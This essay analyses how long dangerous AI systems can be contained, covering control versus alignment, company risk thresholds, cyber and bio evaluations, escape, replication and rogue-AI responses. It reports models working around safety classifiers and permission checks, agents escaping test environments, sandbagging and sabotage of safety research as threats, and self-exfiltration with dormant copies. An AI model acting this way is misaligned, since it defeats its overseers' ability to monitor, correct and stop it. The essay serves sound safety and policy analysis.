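# How Long Dangerous AI Systems Can Be Contained

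## The bet that containment will hold for a time

AI containment means keeping an AI system's effects within limits that people have set, whatever the system tries to do. It matters most for systems that could otherwise cause serious harm. Many plans for advanced AI are based on the expectation that people will be able to contain such systems for some time. Developers would use that time to learn how to make stronger systems safe. This containable period begins when AI systems first become dangerous and ends when they first become impossible to contain. Nobody knows how long it will last, or whether that will be long enough to be useful.

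The systems at issue are frontier models and the agents that developers build on them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. By itself, a model only turns input into output; for example, it answers a question. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human involvement. Containment is more pressing for agents because they can change a file or log in to another computer before a person has read their output.

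The two broad ways to keep such a system from doing harm are alignment and containment. Alignment means making the system pursue what its developers or users intend, so that it would be safe without outside restraints. Containment is for cases where alignment has failed or nobody can tell whether it has worked. Researchers often call this kind of containment "control". *Mark Xu's Shortform* describes alignment as ensuring that AIs "do what you want them to do", and control as staying safe and still getting useful work out of the AIs if they are not aligned.

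A bank tries to hire honest people, but it also arranges the vault so that no single employee can empty it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar plan by the AI company Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at most mental work.) The first line of defence is training that aims to produce an aligned model. The second treats the finished model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can reach. Structural constraints are limits that do not rely on a system's good intentions, such as cutting it off from the internet, giving it few permissions, requiring a person's approval for certain actions, and controlling the chips it needs to run.

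Structural constraints on a misaligned system will probably hold only for a time, because the system can use all its abilities to get past them, and those abilities grow with each generation. Alignment, if it works, does not have this weakness, because an aligned system has no reason to get past its limits and so in principle stays safe as it grows more capable. Anyone who relies on containment therefore needs to know what has to be finished before it fails.

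### How the hope became more modest

People proposed confining AI before any AI was capable enough to need it. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, later proposed imposing control from outside. People would surround the machine with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely.

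In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) considered both physical confinement and rules built into the machine's mind, and judged confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow channel to captors who think a million times more slowly. A week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to escape. He objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than one without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

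The locked house is a thought experiment about holding a vastly faster mind for years of its own time. It is a much weaker objection to holding systems that are only somewhat dangerous until something better is ready. The economic argument, however, applies just as well to a restriction that only has to last two years.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy agreed that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and described it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as having learned what people value or not resisting correction. They argued that testing needs barriers because an unsafe system would have a motive to falsify the tests. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they had observed that existing measures looked too burdensome for competitive projects and asked whether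 lighter ones could still reduce the risk.

One of the hopes Karnofsky (2022) described in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* was "limited AI": systems with gaps in their knowledge, a narrow set of skills or only short-run aims, which might still be able to do huge amounts of safety research applicable to later, less limited systems. The same systems might also do huge amounts of research on making AI more powerful, so the hope depends on leading developers putting safety research first until they can make the stronger systems safe. Karnofsky found it "very hard to predict how much caution the world will have". Limited AI overlaps with containment but is not quite the same, because several of the limits are built in during training rather than imposed on the finished model.

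Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, made the idea more precise by describing a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve the world's safety efforts but unable to disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. If the world can slow down only so much, there is a case for doing so in the sweet spot, because a pause achieves more when capable AI systems can work during it. Carlsmith did not think the case was decisive, and wrote that people would be right to doubt a strategy of racing to the brink and promising to brake at the last second. The sweet spot ends in roughly the same place as the containable period, but it begins when AI systems become very useful, while the containable period begins when they become dangerous.

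### Two definitions of the period

Broadly defined, the containable period runs from the first dangerous capability to the first uncontainable one. Some writers call this period the control window, but that term can also have a narrower meaning, covering only systems that would take over from humanity without the constraints but cannot do so with them. The narrower definition came up in a 2026 argument among safety researchers over how to divide effort between alignment and containment.

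The two definitions can give very different answers about the same system. Suppose capability ran along a single scale (it does not), with these invented values. At 100, a system can break into company networks by itself and do serious damage. At 180, it could take over despite ordinary safeguards, and at 200, despite the best safeguards anyone can build. The broad period runs from 100 to 200 and the narrow one from 180 to 200. If capability rises by 10 points a month, the broad period lasts ten months and the narrow one lasts two.

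Suppose a system at 120 has broken out of a test and into another organisation's computers, as AI agents did in several incidents during 2026. The period began two months ago under the broad definition, but it will not begin for another six months under the narrow one, because this system could not take over even if nobody restrained it.

The narrow definition helps isolate what containment research adds, since a safeguard does not prevent a takeover by a system that had no chance of one. But critics have pointed out that it leaves a good deal out. A system too weak to take over might still sabotage the safety research it is helping with, or set up unauthorised copies of itself inside a developer's network, which would strengthen its successors' position. The broad definition is better for estimating how much time people have. Arguments that the window is narrow tend to start from the narrow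 definition, and their conclusions do not carry over unchanged to the broad one.

### Five premises

The bet on a containable period comes apart into five premises:

1. Dangerous capability comes before uncontainable capability.
2. The gap between the two lasts long enough to matter.
3. People recognise that they are in the gap while they are still in it.
4. Everyone who matters actually applies the constraints.
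5. The time yields something that makes later systems safe.

If a single training run produced the first dangerous system, and that system was already beyond containment, there would be no period in which dangerous systems could be contained. Developers would have tested their safeguards only on harmless systems and would have had no smaller failures to learn from.

A gap can also be too short to be useful. Three weeks, for example, would not be enough for most research projects, let alone for passing a law. Carlsmith worries that the world will "blow through the sweet spot so fast it doesn't matter". How quickly that happens depends on the width of the sweet spot, the default speed of progress and people's ability to slow down if they try. Karnofsky thought the most likely reason for passing through it too quickly would be that people chose to, in a race between developers that speeds up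 dramatically once AI systems automate research. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is more pessimistic and predicts no "buffer" at all between the arrival of an AI that can do expert science and the wide use of AI agents where the stakes are high.

The same essay predicts that AGI may have no identifiable moment of arrival, and that people may date it only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. This prediction depends on progress being continuous, which makes sudden leaps less of a concern but also means there may be no clear signal to act on. The recognition delay is the time between a system becoming dangerous and people knowing it and acting on it. This delay reduces the usable part of the containable period. If the containable period lasts twelve months and the delay is seven, the usable period is five.

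The end of the period may be even harder to see than its beginning. Karnofsky warned that methods for keeping AI systems safe, honest and restricted could fail "silently", with the systems still appearing honest and helpful. Similarly, Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may be unable to tell when they will reach a "point of no return" for restraining AI, and therefore recommends a conservative approach.

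One careful developer does not help much if a careless one reaches the same capability. Shah and colleagues concede that an adversary could get around their plan by switching to a system from a developer without the same safeguards. They call governance "equally if not more important" than their technical measures, but leave it outside the scope of their paper. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that the most safety-minded developers lead openly available models by between a few months and a couple of years. That is one writer's estimate, but once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, the limits around the original protect nobody from the copy. Barnett adds that governments could lose the ability to impose limits later if AI hardware spreads, algorithms keep improving or catastrophically dangerous models are released. Vinge's economic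 argument from 1993 still applies here.

Containment could hold for two years and still only postpone the problem, if developers learn nothing more about aligning the next generation of systems in that time. Carlsmith notes that this could happen because people are unable to get useful work out of systems that are capable of it, or because they invest too little in trying. Some researchers think there will be no useful period at all, because AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment by themselves. Containment could also be useful without producing an alignment technique, if it gave people time to reach an enforceable agreement to hold off on stronger systems until someone knows how to make them safe.

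The bet needs all five premises to hold, so it is less likely to succeed than any one premise is to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole bet about 33%. But the premises are not independent. A race between developers would both shorten the gap and weaken the constraints, so those two failures would tend to occur together. Successes can reinforce each other too. Carlsmith notes that better countermeasures widen the sweet spot and that AI labour can help to build them, so some early useful work could extend the time available for more.

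### Why the bet often goes unstated

A developer can make much of this bet implicitly, through a single assumption about how AI progresses. In DeepMind's April 2025 paper, for example, Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They can tolerate some surprises, as long as these are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, each stays within a narrow skill, and no model goes from completely incapable to reliable at a task in one step.

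Because the plan assumes continuity, it only has to work for systems that could plausibly arise over the next several rounds of scaling up, not for arbitrarily capable ones. Developers can test their methods on each generation and correct the flaws before the next. They can also put safeguards in place shortly before they need them. One example in the paper is strengthening the isolated environments in which models run before models become able to copy out their own weights. This schedule assumes a containable period, when systems are dangerous enough to need the safeguards and the safeguards still hold. Shah and colleagues do not need to argue for this period separately, because the continuity assumption already includes it.

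Shah and colleagues have decent evidence for continuity. Large jumps have been rare in technologies that many people were working hard to improve. Scores averaged over many tests follow computing power, and Owen, whose 2024 work they cite, extrapolated them across a tenfold increase in computing power with an error of up to 20 percentage points. On single tasks, most of the reported jumps are 50 points or less. Shah and colleagues also searched the literature for models that had gone from chance to above 90% in one step and found only a few examples. The two they describe each involved an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more.

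But the containable period lies between two capability levels, and we can't infer from smooth progress how far apart they are. If they are close together, a smooth curve will cross both quickly, and an error of 20 points on a broad average might be larger than the whole gap. The levels also depend on particular skills, such as breaking out of a restricted environment. Owen's results are less reassuring here, since performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even where the average was predictable.

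Progress that is continuous in this sense could still be abrupt in calendar time, as Shah and colleagues say. They find it plausible that AI systems will come to automate AI research. That would multiply the research effort, so even if each unit of effort brought only a small advance, capabilities could change sharply within a month. They propose having AI systems take on more of the safety work as well, so that it speeds up too. This works only if developers can get trustworthy safety research out of systems that they do not yet have grounds to trust.

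## When an AI system becomes dangerous enough to need containment

The containable period has no single obvious starting point. AI systems can become dangerous in at least five ways, and a system may be far along in one while still harmless in the others.

A system can give people who intend harm knowledge or practical help that they could not otherwise get, for example in making a biological weapon. It can do this without goals of its own or any ability to act. A system can also carry out cyber attacks, finding and exploiting flaws in other people's computers without a person directing each step. It might do this because an attacker asked it to, or because breaking in was a convenient way to finish an ordinary task.

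Other dangers are less direct. A system that automates enough AI research could produce a dangerous successor even if it could not hurt anyone itself. A system could also sabotage its developer's work by planting flaws in the code that monitors it, steering alignment research towards ideas that will fail, or deliberately doing badly on safety tests (sandbagging). The most extreme danger is that a system could seize power, taking control from people and keeping it against their resistance.

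Any of these abilities could begin the containable period, and they call for different kinds of containment. To keep a model from helping a terrorist, a developer has to limit who can use it and what it will help with. To prevent sabotage, the developer has to limit the model itself, including while it works inside the company. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly distinguishes severe harm from cyber attacks by malicious users from severe harm caused by the model's own unauthorised actions, which can occur during development as well as after release.

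### Systems that are dangerous because of what they lead to

Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four criteria:

1. It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
2. It can substantially aid the development of directly harmful systems.
3. People could modify it so that it causes direct harm.
4. People could modify it so that it aids the development of directly harmful systems.

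A system that is an excellent AI researcher meets the second criterion even if it knows nothing about weapons and refuses every harmful request. When its developer stops training before the system is much use as a researcher, it still meets the fourth criterion if anyone with a copy could add the missing ability with a few weeks of further training.

Barnett defines danger this broadly because the paper is about whether governments will be able to restrain AI development in the future. A government that allows the release of a harmless system may lose that ability if the system can later produce a harmful one. But the broad definition makes it hard to date the start of the containment period, because Barnett sets no limit on the money, skill or time used to modify a model. With enough further training, people could turn almost any large model into a quite different one. Barnett also concedes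 that nobody knows how to measure whether a particular system could set off dangerous AI development by itself.

### Where two companies draw the line

AI companies need thresholds that they can test a model against before releasing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI looks for capabilities that could plausibly lead to such harm, that it can measure, and that let people do something they could not do with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

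Each area has two levels. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. In April 2025, the company had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

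Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a comparable pair of thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. It describes them in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards.

| Area and company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Critical: without human intervention, develops working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a broad goal |
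| Biology and chemistry, OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Biology and chemistry, Anthropic | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | CB-2: could do the job of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |
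| AI research, OpenAI | High: has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

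These three announcements make different claims. In February OpenAI stopped assuming that its models were below High, possibly some time before any model reached that level. In August it again reported only that it could not rule out a dangerous capability. Only the September announcement reported a finding that a model had a dangerous capability.

In September, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that its newest model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably already crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of that model.

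Anthropic also revised its upper threshold for new weapons (CB-2) in May, so that it would better follow the threat the company was worried about (Anthropic, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an independent tracker of company policies, the older wording was mainly about help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it looks like a higher bar, since a model could greatly help a team of experts without being able to replace the best of them. A September finding that a model was below CB-2 therefore rules out less than it would have under the old wording.

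### The evidence on attacks and weapons

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. A complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

A long chain of steps is a demanding test because one failure can end the attack. If the steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely were not, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore double the number of complete attacks. With only ten attempts in each round, though, chance could easily account for the difference between three and six successes. The simulated network also had no defenders to detect and remove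 the intruder. The result is good evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against a well-defended company.

OpenAI used automated tests and expert assessments to reach its Critical finding on Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

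This fits most of the wording of the Critical level. It is doubtful whether it meets the threshold's reference to "many" critical systems, because OpenAI's public account describes detailed results on only a few kinds of software. OpenAI also made the final judgement on its own model, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its release and restricts what it can sell.

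The evidence on biology is less alarming. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the rest without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those without. Trials like this measure what people can do in a laboratory, and written tests of a model's knowledge can be badly misleading about that.

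Those percentages mean that about four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. It also tested models about a year older than the one Anthropic placed at CB-1 in September 2026, so both findings could be correct. Hong and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that 2025 models had passed this opening. The case that 2026 models have passed it depends much more on the developers' own tests, and the obvious way to check those is a similar trial with newer models.

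### Two awkward cases

OpenAI's cyber thresholds set no minimum duration, so a system that can break into well-defended computers in an afternoon but cannot keep to a plan for a week would count as High and perhaps as Critical. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" separately, as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction. The company had not yet set thresholds for this ability because it was still working out what the threat was and how to measure it. It did warn that a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy that could get past its technical restrictions might compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

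A system that can hack but can only stay on task for an afternoon needs containment even without the second ability. A human attacker could do the planning and use the system for one break-in at a time. The system could also escape a test environment within an afternoon, but it could do little afterward because it would lose track of its plan before it had found money and servers or prepared a next step. It is dangerous, but people have a good chance of containing it. This weakness might be temporary, and if better memory or further training would fix it, the system already meets Barnett's third criterion.

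The opposite case is a system that is excellent at AI research but has no directly harmful skills. Tests for weapons knowledge and hacking would find nothing. Barnett would still count it as dangerous because it can help develop harmful systems. OpenAI would too, once it sped up research enough. For a model at the High level in AI self-improvement, OpenAI specifically requires security, such as protection against theft of the model. For one at the High level in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

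It makes some sense to treat an AI system that does AI research more leniently at first. Its successors do no harm unless people build them, run them and give them access to things that matter, so people have several chances to intervene. Those chances shrink as research speeds up. OpenAI's reason for its Critical level is that progress could become too fast for its oversight to identify new risks. Such a system is best treated as needing containment once it can produce a dangerous successor faster than people can examine one. Containing it would mean controlling what its developer does with its results and how much computing power it gets, since its individual actions might all look harmless.

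The case is also a little artificial, because a real system would probably not stay harmless in every other respect for long. A good AI researcher has to find faults in complicated code and manage long experiments across many computers, and both skills are useful to a hacker.

### Takeover or sabotage

The dispute over the narrow definition is partly about whether the period should begin when a system becomes able to take over or earlier, when it becomes able to sabotage. Those who would begin it at the ability to take over point out how hard a takeover would be. A system would have to escape its developer's computers, gather resources and overcome organised resistance, solving many problems that nobody had trained it to solve. Any system that could do all this would be extremely capable, and it would use the same abilities against the safeguards. On this view, the period begins late and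 would probably be short.

But if weaker systems can strengthen their successors' position, as the critics say, much of the outcome could be decided before then. A system helping to build its successor might hide a bad test result, or steer the safety team away from a method that would have worked. If that successor is the first system able to take over, a period that begins with the successor leaves out the events that made it dangerous. An unsupervised copy inside the company would be especially worrying, because it would have time to plan and might gain access to many more tools.

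Safeguards can also be useful before any AI system is plotting. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the research tasks that are hardest to check, simply because cheating is easier. If monitoring cuts that to 2%, developers can trust the work much more.

When containment becomes necessary depends a lot on whether systems too weak to take over would pursue long-term aims of their own. So far, they seem mostly to take shortcuts. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, and very rare cases of it starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and in each case the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 was among the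 most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

AI systems are becoming more able to sabotage, though there is little evidence that they have a motive to. Containment has to hold whatever a system tries to do, so ability is a better guide than motive to when people need it. They first need it when a system becomes capable of sabotage, and Anthropic has already moved some way towards this view. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research, but found this increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. It therefore published a separate assessment of sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* argues, in part, that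 Opus 4.6 was too unreliable on complex tasks to have undermined the company's tests of its alignment. That is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but the argument gets weaker as models become more reliable.

### Which openings AI systems have passed

By Anthropic's criterion, AI systems can now meaningfully help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, but cannot yet replace the experts needed to make new ones. By OpenAI's criterion, Astra crossed the threshold for autonomous cyber attack in September 2026. The British network test gives that claim some independent support, though it involved a different model and an easier target.

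Automated AI research is less settled. Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one year. It rated this risk as low for Mythos 5.1 because the model remained well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers and its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

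Neither company has a numbered threshold for sabotage or for seizing power. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after the disclosure of incidents during cyber tests, citing greater uncertainty. The new rating is well short of a finding that Anthropic's models could seriously sabotage its work, let alone take over.

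Barnett thought existing systems were not yet catastrophically dangerous but warned that new ones soon could be. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's verdict on Astra, unless "catastrophic" means something much worse than thousands of deaths. Barnett gives no numerical threshold for the term. Under the broad definition, the containable period had begun by September 2026, and perhaps as early as February. Nobody has shown that it has begun under the narrow definition, which requires the ability to take over.

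## When a system can no longer be contained

The containable period ends when people can no longer contain a dangerous system. That could mean any of four situations:

1. The system can leave the environment in which people put it.
2. People cannot recall it, or shut down every copy, once it is out.
3. Its operators formally hold it but can no longer understand or overrule it.
4. Stopping it would cost more than society is willing to pay.

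A system can escape without a permanent loss of control, and control can be lost without an escape. A developer might shut down an escaped system the same afternoon, and nobody may be able to control a system that never leaves the data centre.

Definitions of loss of control differ over which of these count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines it much more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. It also describes a scale, from earlier work by Stix and colleagues, that separates how bad the harm is from how hard it is to interrupt. Loss of control is "bounded" if it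 is severe but people can end it, and "strict" if it is severe and persistent. Bounded cases could happen several times during the containable period, whereas a strict case would suggest that the period was over.

### Escaping is easier than staying free

Escape is the easiest of the four situations to recognise, because the system's activity turns up on a computer it had no permission to use. If an agent reaches into other computers while its model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch the model off, but this does nothing to a copy of the weights that has already got out. The ability to leave a test environment is a poor marker for the end of the period in which a system can be contained, because AI agents did this in several incidents during 2026 and nobody has reported that they set up lasting copies of themselves elsewhere.

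To stay free, a system would probably need autonomous replication, the ability to obtain computing power and run copies of itself without human help. It would first have to get its weights out and find computers powerful enough to run them. Renting computers would take money and an account that passes identity checks, and breaking into them would risk discovery. Once a copy was working, the system would have to keep paying or keep hiding, and make new copies faster than people removed the old ones.

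A recall has clearly failed if people shut down every copy of a system they can find and more keep appearing. Success is harder to confirm because, as Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a hostile system could leave dormant copies that restart once people relax their emergency measures. Losing control of a system that cannot be recalled is irreversible, but it might matter less with time. A 2026 model still at large in 2029 would face defenders with much better models, unless it had found a way to improve itself.

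Many escaped systems might be no more than a nuisance. Gruetzemacher sorts hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A "nuisance rogue" may resist shutdown and could do real harm, but it lacks the skill or access that would make it hard to contain. A swarm of agents with modest abilities, spread across cloud servers and home devices, is much harder to remove. It might resemble the computer viruses that people have never eradicated and mostly live with.

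A highly capable system that has just escaped needs a more urgent response. It still depends on computers that people can identify, so people have a short time to cut it off before it spreads. Gruetzemacher calls this the "self-exfiltration window". The worst case is a highly capable system that has survived past this window and become deeply entrenched.

An escaped system would also have to compete with its developer, which would still have far more chips and probably a newer model before long. The escaped copies would have to spend some of their computing power on getting more of it. These disadvantages would be smaller for a model that was very good at hacking or needed little computing power to run.

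### What was still missing in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities that could enable loss of control, but not at sufficient levels. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, a model had copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. But loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities, in sequence and over long periods, outside the laboratory, which Bengio and colleagues judged to be beyond the systems of the time.

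Some of their evidence was already old. Their chart of replication skills covers GPT-4o, released in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Both models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less consistently on the other tasks.

Later evidence has weakened the conclusion about long tasks the most. Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step network attack, which requires an agent to keep track of its progress and recover from dead ends. In the 2026 incidents, agents also used such skills on real organisations' computers. Neither result shows a system finding its own money, passing identity checks and keeping copies running for weeks while people try to remove them. Systems may now be closer to persisting in this way, but nobody has publicly shown that they can.

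More recent reviews do not settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their findings conflicted, so the reviewers rated the evidence "speculative". They rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence leans towards it but has serious weaknesses. This rating is not an estimate of probability. The review came out in October 2026 but covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about a model like Astra.

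Uuk and colleagues also warn that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, nobody should release a capable model onto the internet to find out whether people can recall it. Evidence that a system can no longer be recalled may therefore stay weak until there is an accident.

### The price of stopping a system

Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control incidents into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. The first kind needs a response plan. Such a plan is no use for the second kind, so the only option is to prevent those incidents by changing the conditions that would lead to them.

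Serious incidents can be adversarial, with a system deliberately resisting control, or accidental, as when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to step in. Accidents call for automatic circuit breakers that are set up in advance and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. An adversarial system might wait for a circuit breaker to reset itself. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which progressively more senior officials authorise each step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

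| Class | What the incident justifies | Steps against an adversary | Steps against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local action, up to shutting down one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying AI against the rogue system | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, coordinating internationally | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing |
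| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, at catastrophic cost, to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them |

Gruetzemacher suggests taking a class of measures once the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This seems sensible for accidents whose damage grows steadily. But it could be disastrous against a capable system that has just escaped if officials counted only the damage already done. Their best chance of stopping the system would come while it had done almost no damage, and by the time it had done enough to justify a network shutdown, it might no longer depend on that network. Officials would have to act on expected damage, which is much harder to defend in public.

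*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three extreme measures against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. The others are shutting down the global internet and sending specialised AI tools after the rogue system. Vermeer chose options that someone could, in principle, carry out unilaterally and at short notice.

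None of the study's options looks dependable, according to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All could cause catastrophic collateral damage, and there is a risk of provoking nuclear retaliation. The internet is so distributed that shutting it down completely is nearly impossible. Gruetzemacher replies that even a partial shutdown would disrupt a rogue system, but concedes that copies would probably keep spreading. An AI built to hunt a rogue AI would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, so people would have two systems to contain. Vermeer also suggested digital vermin that would compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, but he was unsure this would work.

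The people in charge may know how to stop a system but decide not to because a shutdown would do too much harm. Unlike a failure to recall every copy, this is reversible, because preparation reduces that harm. Food reserves and backup power would make a long shutdown more survivable, so officials would be more likely to order one. Gruetzemacher also proposes requiring robots to get regular authorisation from infrastructure that people control, enforced in the robots' hardware, and giving power stations physical off-switches that no cyber attack could bypass. These measures would remove some of the ways a system could become impossible to stop.

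Even without an attack, switching off a model can also become very disruptive if hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on it over several years and their staff forget how to work without it. This can happen even if the model has done nothing wrong. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture".

### A chief executive at one fiftieth of the speed

Slow capture can also leave operators unable to understand or overrule a system they still formally control. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that control "is not taken; it is given away", and gives the example of agents that keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. The signs would be undramatic: operators would approve nearly everything, struggle to explain the system's decisions, and find that the organisation could not function when they tried to reverse one. A drill, such as reversing a sample of decisions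 or running a department without the system for a week, would test for this better than a survey. People can regain control lost this way as long as someone still has the skill and authority to do the work another way.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argues that people are close to certain to lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for meaningful control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

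He gives three reasons why people would not keep all five. They would be competing for control with something faster and more strategic than they are. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think too quickly and too deeply for human supervision to have much effect. Competition would also push developers to delegate more and weaken their existing controls.

Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, explains that the staff then develop well-meaning procedures for getting round an executive who is hardly ever available, and real authority gradually moves to the people who can act in time. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the comparison "quite persuasive".

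The argument about drift is persuasive. Drift can happen without anyone in the company being disloyal, so better alignment would not obviously prevent it. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the captors and wanted to get out, but a 50-fold difference in speed and ordinary impatience are enough for drift.

A slow executive can still refuse to sign. Suppose the company, left alone, could finish a project in 24 hours by the executive's clock. With ten one-hour approvals, during which all work stopped, the project would take 34 hours, which is still extraordinarily fast. With 200 approvals it would take 224 hours, or more than nine days. The executive keeps control in both cases, but the approvals delay the project. The executive loses control by deciding that the delay is too long, or by signing without reading. That makes competition the strongest of Aguirre's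 three arguments, because a company that needs ten signatures will beat a rival that needs 200.
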